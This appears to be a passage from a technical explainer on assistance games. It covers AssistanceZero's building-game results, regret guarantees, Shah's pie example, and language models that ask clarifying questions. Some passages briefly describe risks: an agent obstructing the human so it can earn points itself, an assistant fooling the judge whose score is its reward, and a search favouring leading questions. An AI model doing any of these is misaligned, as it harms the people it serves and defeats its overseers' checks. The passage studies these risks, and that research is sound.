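Laidlaw and colleagues' game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the human sees the finished house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Both players can move, place blocks and break blocks. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the structure a step closer to the blueprint and loses 1 point if it takes the structure a step further away. The blueprints came from a collection of houses people designed in Minecraft, and the tests used houses that were not used in training.

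The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a network's behaviour according to the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. When the blueprint was hidden, the agent at first built none of the house, and even after extensive tuning it built only 7%. An untrained agent usually places the wrong block. For example, if it is right one time in ten, it loses 0.8 points per block on average, so it learns to build almost nothing before it learns to interpret what the human is doing.

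Rewarding the agent only for its own actions helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the agent might gain by preventing the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

### Predicting the house and searching ahead

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, learns to predict the goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move from the rules of the game. In the building game, the result also depends on what the human does next and what the blueprint looks like, so the network has to predict both. It takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

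- how promising each of the agent's actions is
- the total reward it expects from this point on
- the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house
- the probability of each action the human might take next

The third output is the agent's belief about θ, given as 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These are enough to estimate the reward for a move because points depend on one block at a time. They would not be enough if, say, the human cared only that all four walls matched.

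Before each move, the agent runs many simulations:

1. It chooses an action for itself, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations and promising ones that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the new state of the grid and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, takes the network's estimate of the reward from there, and uses the result to update the values of the actions that led to it.

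The network predicts the house again for each simulated history, which includes the simulated human's actions. The search therefore accounts for what the agent would learn along the way, as Everitt and colleagues say a direct Bayesian learner must.

After each batch of training games, the program adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the rewards, human actions and blueprints more accurately. The table compares how the trained agents performed when helping a simulated human who had limited time to build.

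| Agent | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| AssistanceZero, no search after training | 80% | 158 | 27% |

### Simulating the builder

AssistanceZero trains with a simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared several. Two were reinforcement learners trained to build the house for maximum reward, and one of these was approximately noisily rational. Others imitated recordings of 18 games in which five people built houses, half the time with help from an experienced player. The last kind, piKL, combined imitation with tree search to choose actions that were both rewarding and typical of people.

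| Simulated human | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed alone after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO, roughly noisily rational) | 12.2 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 2.0 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Imitation predicted individual actions well, but its small errors added up and it finished less of the house. The combined model predicted actions nearly as accurately as imitation and built at about the speed of a person. When the researchers tested each agent with all the simulated humans, the agents trained with reward-maximising models did worst, so the noisily rational model, though convenient for proofs, was a poor basis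 for helping people here.

### A study with sixteen people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two agents trained much like current AI assistants. The first, like a code autocomplete program, learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint. The second was the first agent trained further to copy an experienced human assistant. With the combined model as the builder, these agents reduced the builder's work from 245 block actions to 240 and 241. AssistanceZero reduced it by 27%, to 179.

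The paper doesn't compare its method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots. Raters would have had to judge single actions, and more than half of an agent's actions are movements, which are hard to rate on their own.

In the human study, each of the 16 participants built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the agent that copied a human assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in random order. They rated the copying agent's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Its ability to learn from corrections impressed them. If it had built the walls too high and the human broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

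The study is good evidence that an agent trained on an assistance game can help real people with a goal it has to infer, but it tested safety very little. The participants had no off switch, the agent could not change what they wanted or falsify what they saw, and a wrong block was easy to remove. The true goal was always among those the agent could represent, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the prior excludes it.

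AssistanceZero also learned to predict blueprints by comparing its predictions with the actual blueprints. Developers have no comparable record of what people truly want from a household robot or a personal assistant. They could train an agent on written goals, but it would then learn to infer what people write about their goals, which may leave out things they forget to mention.

### A guarantee for repeated one-step games

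AssistanceZero has no guarantee about how close it gets to the best possible pair of policies. The learning algorithms that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published in July 2026 have the 63% guarantee described earlier, but only for a repeated one-step game, which is a much simpler setting.

Even a one-step game with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player has 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, joint policies. Like Malik and colleagues' update, the algorithm uses the fact that the agent's responses determine the human's best policy. The agent's policy works like a menu in which each item pairs a human action with the agent's response, and the human picks the best item for the current θ.

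Each new item helps less as the menu grows. In the office-supply game, a menu that offers only staples is worth 46 points on average. Adding paperclips raises this to 69, and then adding the mixed batch raises it only to 69.27. Computer scientists already had efficient methods for problems with diminishing returns, and the 63% guarantee comes from these methods.

The agent runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action, and the only information it needs is its own actions and the rewards it receives. It therefore plays an assistance game without keeping a probability distribution over θ, so it lacks an uncertain agent's reasons to ask questions or defer.

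The guarantee doesn't cover preferences that change in response to earlier rounds, as they might if an assistant influences its user. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn in that case. The algorithms' running time is also polynomial in the number of possible preferences, which is manageable for ten preferences but not for 10⁴⁰⁰.

### Making the crust before asking about the filling

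Because assistance games are hard to solve, a developer might prefer to learn the reward first and then optimise it. Rohin Shah and colleagues explain the disadvantages of this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In their example, a robot is baking a pie for Alice, who may want apple, blueberry or cherry. The robot can't reach Alice while she is at the office, but all three pies use the same crust.

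Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 10 points, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Alice will be home in an hour. Making the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. Each hour she waits after getting home subtracts 2 points.

| What the robot does | Chance of the right pie | Alice's wait | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the filling and bakes at once | 1/3 | 1 hour | 1.3 |
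| Waits to ask Alice, then makes the whole pie | 1 | 2 hours | 6 |
| Makes the crust, asks Alice, then adds the filling | 1 | 1 hour | 8 |

A robot that must finish learning before it acts can't choose the last plan. Alternating between learning and acting doesn't solve the problem if the robot doesn't expect to learn more when it chooses its actions. It would start a pie with a guessed filling as soon as it could act, instead of leaving the choice open. The stationary reward function in Everitt and Hutter's report has the same fault.

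An assistance agent can also limit itself to questions that matter for its plans. A robot whose only task is to learn Alice's reward function might ask what colour she would paint her house, although nobody plans to paint it. An assistance agent can also learn from what people do while it helps them. If Alice starts collecting ingredients, the agent can infer that she is baking and fetch the mixing bowl. AssistanceZero learns this way when someone breaks a block it has misplaced.

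These advantages concern how the finished system behaves, not how developers train it. Training on human ratings could in principle produce an agent that makes the crust and waits, although rating replies one at a time makes this less likely.

### Language models that ask before acting

In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training language models on assistance games, but left this as future work. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this would reduce the incentive to deceive, because fooling the simulated user would not fool a judge that had read the description. But an assistant that could fool the judge would still gain from it, because the judge's score would be the assistant's reward.

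In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the theory without any training. Their system, REVOIR, uses an existing language model to write several guesses about what the user means (five in the main experiments) and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its final response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

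Whether to ask also depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure which of two things a user means. A right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the user loses 0.1 points by answering a question or correcting a mistake. If the assistant has only one attempt, answering at once is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, answering at once is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should answer without asking. This holds only if the user will notice the mistake and can undo it.

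REVOIR changed its behaviour in this way on a set of ambiguous questions. When the simulated user could correct it, it asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer clarifications in total than the other methods did. In a simulated kitchen with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences after seeing examples of other users. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than a system that always asked, so it must have made better use of the answers.

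Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off well. When allowed to reason for longer, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

Language models also simulated the users in these experiments. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer. REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real users is an important next step.

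Other work finds that language models carry some information about their own uncertainty but use it unreliably. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told three vision-language models to ask for clarification if they were unsure which object a speaker meant. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or turn it into a suitable question. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a task in which three models placed pieces as instructed. The models asked more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out, and nearly all their questions named the unclear piece. But this uncertainty signal was too weak to trigger questions reliably, and GPT-5 asked far more questions than the others.

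Several groups train models to ask clarifying questions. *CLAIM* (2026) has different language models answer the same request, groups the answers by meaning and treats a wide spread as a sign that the request is ambiguous. It then uses these requests as training examples. This method would miss a request that all the models misread in the same way. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a single model to follow numbers in its prompt that set the penalty for asking questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to keep their questions within the amount of effort users choose to give. The last two methods are close to training on an assistance game, since the model has to weigh the value of an answer against the user's time.

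A developer can also represent uncertainty in the reward model, for example by training several reward models on the same human ratings. Suppose three of them give one reply scores of 9, 9 and 3, and another reply 6, 6 and 6. The first reply has the higher average, but a cautious developer could train on the lowest score and favour the second. This discourages replies that only some of the reward models score highly. It does not make the finished assistant uncertain about what its user wants, because the assistant doesn't use the reward models during a conversation or update them when the user answers a question.

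### How far these systems are from an integrated predictor

Nobody appears to have built an integrated Bayesian reward predictor except at a small scale. Malik and colleagues' cooking agent comes close, because it uses one exact posterior to predict and interpret the human's actions, but it is uncertain only about the recipe. The larger systems replace the posterior with approximations, and Theorem 27 doesn't cover them.

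That theorem needs a single distribution for predicting and interpreting the data, but AssistanceZero predicts the human's actions and the blueprint with separate outputs of one network, and nothing forces the two to agree. Suppose the network gives a 50% chance that a certain block should be stone. It also gives a 60% chance that the human will place stone nearby, which would raise the first probability to 90%. Otherwise, that probability would fall to 20%. The expected future probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, whereas a Bayesian agent's would be 50%. A plan to make that block stone on the next turn, whatever the human does, would then appear to be worth 0.24 points when it is worth nothing. If some of the agent's actions produced such errors more than others, the search would favour those actions, much as an agent with a naive predictor favours the leading question.

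The trained agent may not use its explicit beliefs. AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly. The agent then doesn't directly use the predicted blueprint to choose its actions. Any uncertainty that guides it is inside the network, and nobody has checked that this uncertainty behaves like a probability distribution.

REVOIR keeps its beliefs in plain language, so a developer can read them. Unlike an exact Bayesian agent, it can also add an intention that was missing at the start, because its language model can propose new guesses after each message. This departure from Bayes' rule could help. But a language model also weights the guesses, based on how well it rates their fit with the conversation, and nothing guarantees that it will discount an answer that its own question made inevitable. The experiments measured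 whether REVOIR asked useful questions and did not include any leading ones.
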